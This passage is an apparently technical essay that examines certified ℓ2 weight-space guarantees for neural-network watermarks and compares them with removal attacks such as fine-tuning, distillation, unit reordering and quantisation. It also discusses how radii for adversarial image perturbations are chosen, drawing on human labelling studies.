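I would not apply these distances to ResNet-18, because Chen and colleagues found that the stable region grows with model size, and their smallest models didn't show it clearly. But the comparison illustrates why the accuracy of the worst model in a ball describes the ball poorly.

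### Equal accuracy and equal weights

Bansal and colleagues justify the limit by calling the 8.4% model indistinguishable from any randomly initialised one. That is true of its test accuracy but not of its weights, which an owner checking a smoothed watermark has. The 8.4% model's weights are within a distance of 1.8 of the original's. A rough calculation from the default settings of PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, puts a freshly initialised ResNet-18 at least 40 or so away. A simple comparison of the weights would therefore show which of the two came from the owner.

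The watermark could also distinguish the ruined copy from a random network. If a certificate extended to 1.8 with a high guaranteed score, the ruined copy would still give the preset answers under the smoothed test, while a random network would give them about as often as chance. "Indistinguishable" therefore has to mean "equally useless as a classifier". The argument is then that a thief gains nothing from a ruined copy, so the owner gains little from recognising it.

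### When extra protection does harm

Protecting ruined copies is unnecessary but harms nobody. A ball that included models other people had trained honestly would do harm, because a high guaranteed score would make those models look stolen. This is unlikely at current radii for the watermarks discussed here. On CIFAR-10, the voting method of Jiang, Fang and Gong certified all the preset answers up to a radius of 1.25, while none of their 50 independent models gave more than 15% of those answers under the same test. If the certificate is correct, all 50 must lie farther than 1.25 from the original.

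The owner also can't make an honest model fail by training for a larger radius. The outputs of someone else's network on the trigger images depend on its weights and the trigger set, and the owner's training doesn't change those outputs. A certified ball can contain an honest model with a high trigger score only if that model would have scored high anyway.

A badly chosen trigger set, such as pictures of dogs with the preset label "dog", could cause this. The certified radius might then be very large even though the test identifies nothing. Bansal and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives the preset labels less often than chance, and their certificate doesn't verify that assumption. A large certified radius is therefore not a reason to choose a watermark until someone has tested the watermark on independent models.

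An owner is more likely to make false claims by lowering the score threshold for an accusation to advertise a larger radius. To catch every copy covered by the 5% guarantee at radius 1.2, the owner would have to accuse anyone whose model scores 5% or more. In the tests by Jiang, Fang and Gong, independent models had a median score of 12% under median smoothing, so this rule would accuse at least half of the honest developers.

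### What the attack may have missed

Each accuracy in the attack table is an upper bound on the lowest accuracy within that radius. The attack found a model with 76.2% accuracy within 0.8 of the original, so the ball of radius 0.8 is not sufficient at a threshold of 80%. The 80.5% at radius 0.6 is weaker evidence, because a better attack might find a less accurate model. The true sufficient radius may therefore be smaller than the measured one, and even many failed attacks cannot set a lower limit on it.

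The toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker changes only a. The product a·b leaves the permitted range once a moves by more than 0.1, so the attacker reports a sufficient radius of 0.1. A smaller change is enough if both weights move together. The nearest point to (1, 1) with a·b = 1.1 has both weights equal to √1.1, or about 1.049, and is 0.069 away. The measured radius is almost 50% too large because the attacker did not try changing both weights.

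With 11 million directions there is more room for such mistakes. Bansal and colleagues do not report how the result changes with more steps, other step sizes or several starting points. Jiang, Fang and Gong used 25 times as many steps for their own attack on the weights. With images, as described earlier, better attacks lowered one defence's accuracy from 61.8% to 11.3%. A much smaller drop would affect the choice of radius here. If a stronger attack found models three percentage points less accurate at every radius, the sequence of accuracies would begin 82.8%, 79.5%, 77.5%, and both the 80% and the 82% thresholds would give a radius of 0.2.

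Even without a better attack, the margin at 0.6 is thin. If the team measured accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so 80.5% is barely above 80% as an estimate for new pictures. The procedure also rounds down to the last passing radius in a table with steps of 0.2, which can make the chosen radius slightly too small. We can't rely on this to offset the attack's error, because nobody knows which is larger.

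A watermark certified at radius 0.6 is also certified at every smaller radius, so it still passes if the true sufficient radius is 0.3. But overestimating the radius might lead an owner to give up test accuracy for an unnecessarily large radius, or to mistake a failure near the edge of the ball for a real attack even though the model that lost its watermark no longer works.

The same error affects the 1.8 limit. Bansal and colleagues call their certified radius substantial compared with the range of meaningful radii. If a stronger attack found a useless model at 1.2, that range would shrink, and a certificate for radius 1 would seem to cover most of it instead of just over half, although it protected exactly the same models. A classifier whose ordinary accuracy is fragile in a single direction would therefore seem easy to protect, even if thieves had plenty of other directions to move in.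 The range measures how large a sufficient ball can be, not how many working copies lie outside the ball.

### A lower limit on test accuracy

A certificate for test accuracy would add a lower limit, C(ε), to the attack's upper limit:

C(ε) ≤ A(ε) ≤ Â(ε).

The largest radius at which C(ε) stays above the threshold would be proven sufficient. For example, if someone certified at least 80% accuracy up to radius 0.3, the largest sufficient radius at that threshold would be at least 0.3, and the attack at 0.8 would give the upper bound.

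If each weight in the toy network varies by up to h, the product stays between (1 − h)² and (1 + h)². This is within the permitted range for h up to 0.0488. The ball of radius 0.0488 fits inside the square of allowed weights, so 0.0488 is a proven radius. The true radius is 0.069, and the attacker who changed only the weight a reported 0.1.

No published work appears to give such a limit for a watermarked ResNet-18, or for any image classifier of that size, over an ℓ2 ball of weights. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives one partial result. It certifies that a small fully connected network keeps its label for a given picture when every weight in one layer may change by up to ε. The method bounds the network's outputs above and below by linear functions of the changed weights, and increases ε until the bounds no longer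 guarantee that the right label scores highest.

One could use such certificates to get a lower limit on accuracy by counting the test pictures that the network labels correctly throughout the ball. This limit may be lower than the true worst-case accuracy. Suppose one change to the weights makes the network mislabel only the first of two pictures, and another change makes it mislabel only the second. If every altered model still labels at least one picture correctly, the worst accuracy is 50%, but the count is zero because neither picture is safe from every change.

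The proven radii are also small. For a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues certify changes of up to 0.027 per weight in the last layer, but only 0.000004 in the seventh, because the linear limits get looser with every layer they pass through. An attack that made the network mislabel chosen pictures changed weights by up to 0.15 in the last layer and 0.036 in the seventh, about 6 and 9,000 times the certified radii. Some of this gap may come from the attack, which also had to keep other pictures correctly labelled and so may not have found the smallest damaging change.

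*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler formula for the last layer. If each of its weights may change by up to ε, the lead of one class over another can shrink by at most 2ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of that layer's inputs. With a lead of 3 and a sum of 100, the label cannot change for any ε below 0.015. For earlier layers, the formula also multiplies by a measure of the size of each later layer, which again makes the guarantee weak in deep networks.

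Interval bound propagation also works for whole regions of weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to find limits for every weight that training could produce if someone tampered with the training data in specified ways. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from such a region and derives an upper limit on the loss for each example that holds for every model in the region. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a limit below about 0.69 means that every model in the region gives the right label a probability above one half, so these limits could also be turned into a guarantee of accuracy. The paper describes interval limits as sound but generally loose.

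Per-weight limits fit an ℓ2 ball especially badly. To cover the ball of radius 0.6, they must allow each of the 11 million weights to move by 0.6, which includes moving all of them by that much at once, a change of length about 2,000. It would be surprising if a network still worked after that, so the calculation would almost certainly prove nothing about the much smaller ball.

Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty, and Chen and colleagues have used it on a measure of performance. They bound the average benchmark score of noisy copies after the weights move a distance d:

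new average ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(old average) − d/σ).

For Qwen2.5-7B with σ = 0.003, they established an average score of at least 0.9 on a safety test built from harmful requests. The formula guarantees an average of about 0.83 after the weights move by 0.001, 0.61 after 0.003 and 0.24 after 0.006. This is a certified lower limit on a score over an ℓ2 ball of weights, the form the watermark problem needs. But a move of 0.003 spread evenly over seven billion weights changes each by less than one ten-millionth, and they call the guarantee loose.

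An owner could also apply the percentile bound from the watermark certificate to test accuracy. At radius 0.6 with σ = 1, the median accuracy would provably stay above 80% if about 73% of the noisy copies scored above 80%. Bansal and colleagues do not report how their noisy copies score on ordinary pictures. The scores are probably low, because they trained those copies only on the trigger set. A smaller σ would preserve more of the ordinary accuracy but reduce the radius that can be certified.

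Such a result would still describe the smoothed accuracy, whereas a thief runs the model without noise. An owner could redefine a working copy as one whose noisy versions usually work, so that the accuracy and watermark guarantees would refer to the same kind of test. But this definition would exclude any stolen model that works well without noise but fails with it, even though such a model would still be useful to a thief.

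If an attack removes a watermark somewhere in the ball, the owner can run the resulting model on the test set to see whether it still works. This is easier than finding a lower limit and requires no knowledge of the rest of the ball. The owner needs a lower limit only to prove that the whole ball is sufficient.

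## Useful models outside the certified radius

Suppose an owner could prove that every model within a distance of 0.6 from the original still works. The certified ball would then be a sufficient set, but a thief could move the model outside it and keep it working by training it a little more. Bansal and colleagues measured how quickly this happens with their own ResNet-18 models by giving the attacker as much data as the owner had used and recording how far the weights had moved after each epoch.

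They tried three kinds of further training. Fine-tuning uses pictures with correct labels. In distillation, the stolen model labels the pictures itself, and the thief trains a copy on either its top answer for each picture (hard labels) or its full list of probabilities (soft labels). The learning rate, which scales each training step, was 0.0001 or 0.001. These are the distances for CIFAR-10:

| Further training | Lower rate, 1 epoch | Lower rate, 10 epochs | Higher rate, 1 epoch | Higher rate, 10 epochs |
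|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.85 | 8.45 | 19.93 | 45.73 |
| Hard-label distillation | 2.41 | 5.88 | 19.40 | 38.04 |
| Soft-label distillation | 2.06 | 4.38 | 19.29 | 27.34 |

The certificates for these models are of little use beyond a radius of 1. At the lower rate, dividing 1 by the first-epoch distances gives 0.35 to 0.49 of an epoch, which is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' estimate of a third to a half. At the higher rate, it gives about 0.05. Bansal and colleagues also give an overall range of 0.03 to 0.3 epochs without saying which radius they used, but a radius of 0.6 reproduces that range on CIFAR-10.

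Even these fractions are probably too large, because they assume that the weights move at a steady speed. The attacks used Adam, a common training method whose first step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. With 11 million weights and a learning rate of 0.0001, that step is about 0.33 long, so three or four steps in similar directions would reach a radius of 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first step alone is about 3.3 long.

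This weakens one argument for measuring attacks by distance, which is that the radius reflects how much computing the thief must do. If no gradient is longer than L and the learning rate is r, each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by at most rL, so leaving a ball of radius ε takes at least ε/(rL) steps. Bansal and colleagues point out the dependence on ε/(rL) but mistakenly call it an upper limit. The limit also does not apply to the attacks they ran, because those used Adam, which rescales the gradients.

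This training produces useful models. In a separate test, fine-tuning the whole network raised its accuracy by four percentage points, because the attacker had images that the owner had not used. A copy that gains accuracy belongs to P under any tolerance for lost accuracy, although other models at a distance of only 1.8 from the original are useless.

### Reordering the hidden units

Further training changes both a network's weights and what it computes, while reordering the hidden units changes only the weights. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, A and B. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network multiplies each unit's value by an outgoing weight and adds the results. If A has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, and B has 4 and 1, the output for x = 1 is 5·2 + 1·4 = 14.

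Swapping the two units, together with their weights, gives an output of 1·4 + 5·2, which is still 14. The output is also unchanged for every other x, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But the list of weights has changed from (2, 4, 5, 1) to (4, 2, 1, 5), a distance of √(4 + 4 + 16 + 16), or about 6.3.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the proof for a hidden layer of any size. Write the network as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and σ is the function that each unit applies. Let Q be a matrix that reorders the units, and replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Qᵀ. Then

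W₂Qᵀσ(QW₁x) = W₂QᵀQσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after it gives the same result. The second works because Qᵀ undoes Q. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, prove the same for the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They treat reordering as a serious attack on ownership tests that compare weights directly, since it needs no retraining and takes the thief almost no effort.

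A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 orderings, nearly all of which give a different list of weights for the same function. These lists can be far apart, because randomly reordering a list of numbers that average about zero moves it by roughly 1.4 times its Euclidean norm. Under PyTorch's default settings, the main weights of a fresh ResNet-18 have a norm of about 40, so a thorough reordering would move them by more than 50. Training changes that norm, but hardly enough to bring the reordered copy within a distance of 1 of the original.

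If σ only replaces negative values with zero, the thief can rescale a unit, as in the earlier example of doubling and halving its weights, by an arbitrarily large factor. This can move the weights any distance while the copy still works. No ball of finite radius in weight space therefore contains every working copy, so a necessary ball does not exist.

Reordering and rescaling account for only part of P. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the strictest kind of symmetry as a change that preserves the output for all possible data. A thief's copy only has to classify ordinary pictures about as well as the original, which is a much weaker requirement.

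The guarantee holds within the certified radius of every reordered copy of the model, even when the copy itself lies outside the original's radius. The smoothed test adds noise of the same scale to every weight, so adding noise to a reordered model produces the same mix of networks as adding noise to the original and then reordering. Reordering doesn't change a network's answers, so the two models have exactly the same smoothed trigger-set accuracy. Bansal and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it fits their finding that trigger-set accuracy was still 100% after an attack that shuffled the units. The argument fails for rescaling, which makes some weights larger or smaller relative to the noise.

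One could account for this by reordering one model to match the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance. *Perspective* (2017), a paper on the energy landscapes of machine learning, suggested that a more rigorous distance would take such symmetries into account. Reordering might also bring independently trained models closer together. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different starting points are far apart in weight space but compute similar functions, and they may be close after reordering. If they were close enough, a certificate would cover them too, and they would be mistaken for stolen models. There is no sign of this among the 50 independent models that Jiang, Fang and Gong tested, since their low trigger scores also place them outside the certified radius of every reordered copy.

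This does not help with a fine-tuned copy. The copy is presumably closer to the original than to any reordering of it, so if it is outside the ball, only experiments can show whether the watermark is still there.

### What happened to the watermark outside the ball

Bansal and colleagues ran their attacks for 50 epochs and then tested the watermark with both the smoothed check that the certificate requires and a plain check without noise. For comparison, they also ran the plain check on an ordinary watermark trained without noise. These are the trigger-set accuracies for CIFAR-10:

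| Attack | Smoothed check | Plain check | Ordinary watermark, plain check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, lower rate | 100% | 9% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning, higher rate | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Hard-label distillation | 100% | 81% | 30% |
| Soft-label distillation | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Hard-label distillation with regularisation | 0% | 27% | 8% |

In the first four rows the smoothed watermark survived completely, far outside its certified radius, probably because the noise is much larger than the attack. After ten epochs the weights had moved by at most 46, while noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 3,300. In most directions, a move that small barely changes how the noisy copies behave, but the certificate must also cover the direction that would change their behavior most.

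On the plain check, however, fine-tuning lowered the score to about chance, slightly below that of the ordinary watermark. An owner who could only query the fine-tuned model would have found no evidence of theft, even though a check using its weights would have given a perfect score.

On MNIST, the smoothed watermark also survived every attack except regularised distillation. On CIFAR-100, it survived soft-label distillation and fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, but hard-label distillation reduced trigger-set accuracy to 5% and fine-tuning at the higher learning rate reduced it to zero. Bansal and colleagues warn that each score reflects a single point in an attack, and that trigger-set accuracy sometimes swung widely as an attack progressed.

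Distillation with regularisation, which penalises large weights, removed the smoothed watermark on all three datasets. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the weights farther, but these runs also used a much higher learning rate, so the penalty may not be the cause. They list no test accuracies for these runs, so it is unclear whether the copies without a watermark were still useful.

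They defend distance as a rough measure of an attack's strength, arguing that stronger attacks tend to move the weights farther. This holds within the first epoch at the lower learning rate, where fine-tuning moves the weights most and soft-label distillation least. It does not hold across learning rates. Soft-label distillation at the higher rate moved the weights by 27 in ten epochs, yet the plain watermark was still intact after 50. Fine-tuning at the lower rate moved them by only 8 in ten epochs, but it had removed the plain watermark by the end.

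### Testing the stolen copy directly

A fair test of removal has to check that the copy still works. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for image classifiers, count an attack as successful if it meets two conditions:

- The copy's watermark score is below the threshold for claiming ownership.
- Its test accuracy is at most five percentage points below that of the watermarked original.

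The second condition directly tests membership in P, with "similar" defined as a loss of five points or less. It does not depend on distance, so it applies equally to reordered, fine-tuned and newly trained models.

For the model that Bansal and colleagues attacked, a limit of five percentage points would set the threshold at 81%, slightly looser than their 82%, but it leads to the same radius of 0.4.

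The score threshold matters more. Lukas and colleagues tested unmarked models and set their thresholds so that about one in twenty of these would pass by chance. For CIFAR-10, the thresholds were 7% for overlaid content, 15% for unrelated pictures and 49% for a noise pattern. Bansal and colleagues used 30% in their removal tests, which involved only the text overlay. For the noise pattern, Bansal and colleagues certify 47% at radius 1, which would fall just short of the 49% threshold set by Lukas and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Lukas and colleagues used a different network and no smoothing.

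Bansal and colleagues applied the criterion to 11 more attacks and report that none removed the watermark from both checks within an hour, so an owner able to run both would have recognised every copy. But the certificate covers only the smoothed check, and three kinds of fine-tuning reduced the score on that check to zero, two of them in about half a minute. All three also raised the model's test accuracy, by between 0.3 and 2.2 points, so they succeeded on the smoothed check alone. If the certificate is correct, the three copies must lie more than 1 from the original, because it guarantees a score of 51% within that distance. They are useful models without the certified watermark, in P but outside the ball.

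Lukas and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They tested 11 watermarks whose designers had claimed robustness after trying a fairly small set of attacks, and none withstood every attack in the survey. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could remove each watermark while lowering the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. No single attack removed all 11, but combinations of attacks did.

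A weight ball cannot describe some of these attacks. In model extraction, the thief trains a new network, possibly with a different design, on the original's answers, so there may be no matching weights to measure a distance between. In input preprocessing, the thief alters each picture before the model sees it, which can weaken a watermark without changing any weights. Reordering defeated only one of the 11 watermarks, which the owner reads from the activity of particular hidden units. It does not affect watermarks that depend only on the model's answers.

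### Lists of transformations for language models

Most recent ownership tests for language models come with a list of transformations instead of a radius. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as surviving changes such as fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the network) and merging (combining the model's weights with another model's). The survey also covers fingerprints, which identify a model by features it already has, so the owner doesn't have to add a mark.

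*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a typical watermark of this kind. It stores a string of secret bits in the model's internal representations of facts it already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A thief who wants to keep the knowledge should therefore tend to keep the bits. Dai and colleagues tested the watermark against distillation, merging, quantisation (which stores each weight with fewer digits) and two forms of fine-tuning. On average, they misread 0.95% of the bits with access to the weights and 1.21% without it.

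Such a list covers much of P that a ball misses, because its entries are changes people make to models they intend to use. Tang and colleagues, for example, compared Llama-2-7B with versions pruned to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and then retrained. The ℓ2 distance between models of such different sizes isn't defined. A fingerprint that compares the weights directly showed almost no similarity after this pruning. Their method, which compares how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state, still matched the smaller models to the original.

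Even mild quantisation can move a model's weights outside a small certified ball. If the weights in a ResNet-18 ranged from −0.25 to 0.25, storing them in 8 bits would round each to the nearest multiple of about 0.002. The typical error would be only 0.0006, but over 11 million weights the change would have a length of about 1.9. Quantisation was one of the 11 attacks that Bansal and colleagues ran, and the smoothed watermark stayed at 100% after it. That result can be included in a list of tested attacks, but a certificate of radius 1 may not cover it.

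Testing a list of models gives results only for those models, so the owner loses the certificate's minimum over every model in a ball, including those nobody has built. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests merging unusually thoroughly, with four methods and nine mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9, or 36 combinations for each model, but it omits a weight of 0.05. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests pruning at 20% and 50%, and fine-tuning on four collections of text. Survival at those settings makes survival at 35% pruning, or after fine-tuning on a fifth collection, likely, but doesn't prove it. Averages over a list also hide its weakest entry, which is the one a thief would choose.

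Qi and colleagues found that a watermark can be weakened by weight changes much smaller than the random ones it withstands. Besides their own certified watermark, they tested SleeperMark, an earlier one for the same image generator. When they moved the SleeperMark model's weights in a random direction, detection dropped noticeably at a size of 0.009. In the most damaging direction they could find, a change 30 times smaller (0.0003) was enough.

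Ordinary fine-tuning behaved like the random change. After 2,000 steps on any of four picture collections, they still detected SleeperMark at least 98% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Attacks aimed at the watermark within small ℓ2 balls had a very different effect:

| Largest ℓ2 change allowed | SleeperMark detected |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.1% |
| 0.6 | 6.0% |
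| 0.8 | 0% |

SleeperMark would look almost perfect if it were tested only against fine-tuning. The watermark by Bansal and colleagues has the opposite record. It has a robustness proof for a small ball, but it lost its smoothed score under three kinds of fine-tuning. Passing one kind of test therefore doesn't imply passing the other. SleeperMark's failures inside the ball count as removal only if the altered models still generate good images.

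In *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) state that their guarantees do not cover distillation in which the new model may arrange its internal representations freely. They tested a more restricted form of distillation on one version of Llama 3, and the watermark still weakened. They recovered every bit from the untouched model and from one with added noise, but only 62.5% of the bits after distillation. Guessing would recover about half of them.

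A transformation on the list can have its own proof if its form is simple enough. Tang and colleagues prove that their fingerprint is identical for every reordering of a model's units, tested or not, however far the weights move. The proof is possible because reordering has an exact description that doesn't depend on data. Fine-tuning has no such description, because the resulting weights depend on examples that the thief chooses after the owner has released the model.

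## Choosing the radius for images

The watermark researchers chose their radius by running altered models to see whether they still worked. But testing an altered image requires people to look at it, so most researchers take their radii from earlier papers.

### Where 0.3 and 8/255 come from

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ radii are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested classifiers with both radii in 2017. They wrote that the permitted set should capture perceptual similarity and treated the ℓ∞ ball as a natural choice, but they gave no reason for either number. Later researchers have mostly kept these numbers so that scores stay comparable. Melis and colleagues, for instance, say only that they chose their radii to align with recent literature.

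The MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius. A radius this large is workable because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black (0) or white (1). A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding each pixel to black or white undoes the attack. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses such a rounding classifier as an example of a model that is highly robust for a trivial reason. Rounding a colour photograph would destroy its many intermediate values.

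*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because the distortion is then clearly visible. But Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, later trained a network of the same design at 0.4, starting with weaker attacks, and it kept 90% accuracy under attack at that radius. The earlier limit therefore came from the training procedure, not from the visibility of the distortion.

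Scores at the customary radii have risen a lot since 2017:

| Data and radius | Under attack, 2017 | Under AutoAttack, recent | Certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.3% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.8% | 73.71% | 35.84% |

The 2017 figures are from Mądry and colleagues. The certified figures are from Melis and colleagues, and the 94.64% is also from their certified MNIST network. The 73.71%, a record at the time, is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). For CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues also list a higher certified accuracy, 40.39%, for SortNet, a network designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs.

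On MNIST, the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack differ by less than one percentage point, so the robust accuracy of that network is known to within one point. On CIFAR-10, the two recent figures come from very different networks, and the network with 73.71% has no certificate.

### What people saw in altered images

Sharif and colleagues ran three user studies, one for each common norm, to test whether images inside a ball still look the same to people. One group of participants labelled unaltered images, a second labelled images from ordinary attacks on a classifier, and a third labelled images that the team had altered to mislead both people and the classifier. The attacks targeted the robust classifiers from Mądry and colleagues.

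The ℓ0 study used 75 MNIST digits and 201 participants. For the second group, a standard attack program changed an average of 4.9% of the pixels. For the third group, a member of the team edited each digit by hand in a photo editor while watching the classifier's output. These edits changed an average of 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 of the 784.

The other two studies used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and 99 participants each. Here a program made both sets of altered images, with the same limit on the size of the change. It steered the second group's images toward high structural similarity with the originals and the third group's toward low similarity. The table shows how often participants gave the original label:

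| Norm | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each study, changes of about the same size could leave an image recognisable or make people misread it. The balls are therefore not sufficient sets at these radii, if "similar" means "same label". The ordinary ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks alone would not have revealed this, because they barely affected people's answers.

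Participants' confidence suggests that the misleading digits and photographs worked in different ways. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19, close to the 4.47 for unaltered digits. They were fairly sure they were looking at another digit. Confidence fell to about 3 for the misleading photographs, so many of these probably looked unclear rather than like a different object.

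Two of the three radii are far above the customary ones. The ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. The ℓ2 radius of 6 is even larger relative to customary values. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of only 1.74, and *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, for certified training. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by experiment because they found no published limit. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence against the customary CIFAR-10 radius, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

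They also discuss images that a ball leaves out. The slightly rotated and shifted dog and horse from earlier differ from their originals in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values, and their ℓ∞ distance from the originals is at least 27 times the customary radius. Both remain outside the ball when it is shrunk to exclude misleading images.

### Distances between classes

Another way to check a radius is to measure how far apart differently labelled images are. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, some classifier can label every image correctly and keep that label throughout a ball of radius ε. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this by constructing one. They give each class i the score

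f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image in class i) / ε,

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image in the dog class has a dog score of 0, and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than ε changes each score by less than 1, so the dog score stays below 1 and the others stay above it.

They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between differently labelled images in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes. The last column below is half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, which is the largest radius that passes the test on the training set.

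| Collection | Radius considered | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Largest passing radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

To get these figures, the team excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. They used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST, but the usual 0.3 also passes.

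The result shows that the classes in these collections are far enough apart that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict seen in practice comes from current training methods. One of their networks, trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation that randomly switches off units during training, raised their best result from 48.6% to 52.3%.

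*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the role of the amount of training data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for a simple case. For some families of separated data with d input numbers, the ordinary error after n examples shrinks like 1/n, while the error under attack can shrink no faster than d/n. So a good classifier can exist at a given radius even when nobody has enough data to find it.

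The distance test compares only images that someone has collected, so it doesn't show that every image in the ball keeps its label. The ball also contains images that nobody has photographed or drawn, and a person may give some of these another label. If the classes included every image that a person could label, they would not be separated, because a 3 can be turned into an 8 in tiny steps, as described earlier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that their theorem covers everything the data source could produce but they measured only the images they have.

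On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.1 passes the distance test because twice 0.1 is less than 0.212. Yet in the studies by Sharif and colleagues, participants gave the original label only 36% of the time at that radius when the images were built to mislead them. A requirement that passes the test is consistent with the collected labels, but it may still be wrong for the images in between.

### Changing the true label inside the ball

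Jacobsen and colleagues looked for such images on MNIST, and the same five researchers extended the work in the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if the alteration changes its true label but not the classifier's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Their program, which does not use the classifier under test, starts with a test digit and searches the training digits with other labels. It may rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, slant them or resize them, and it picks the transformed digit closest to the test digit. For the ℓ∞ attack, it moves the test digit toward this target as far as the radius allows. For the ℓ0 attack, it groups the pixels that differ, tries different combinations of groups, and keeps one that looks convincingly like a digit of the new class. To turn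 an 8 into a 3, for example, it only has to erase the strokes on the left.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on the same new label. They also had one of their number alter 50 digits by hand. These are the shares of digits whose label changed:

| Largest ℓ∞ change | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
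|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The ℓ0 attack changed the label of 55% of digits, and successful attacks changed about 26 pixels on average. For ordinary digits, the people labeling them all agreed on 98 out of 100.

Some of these figures are uncertain because the 2019 paper's text and table disagree. The text gives 48% for the ℓ0 attack and 14% for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, while the table gives 55% and 21%. The lower ℓ0 figure fits the other counts, since 34 of the 100 digits kept their label and 18 had no agreed label, leaving 48. The higher figures may count every digit whose most common answer changed. Even at 14%, the usual MNIST ball is not sufficient for a sizable share of digits, although 0.3 easily passes the distance test.

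The researchers next ran several classifiers on the digits whose labels had changed, and recorded how often each classifier agreed with people:

| Classifier | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Trained on PGD attacks at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels first | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The robust classifiers usually kept the old label for the altered digits, which counts as success in the ordinary sense. Binary-ABS scored 60% under ordinary attacks at a radius of 0.4, but at the same radius it disagreed with people's labels on 92% of the successfully altered digits.

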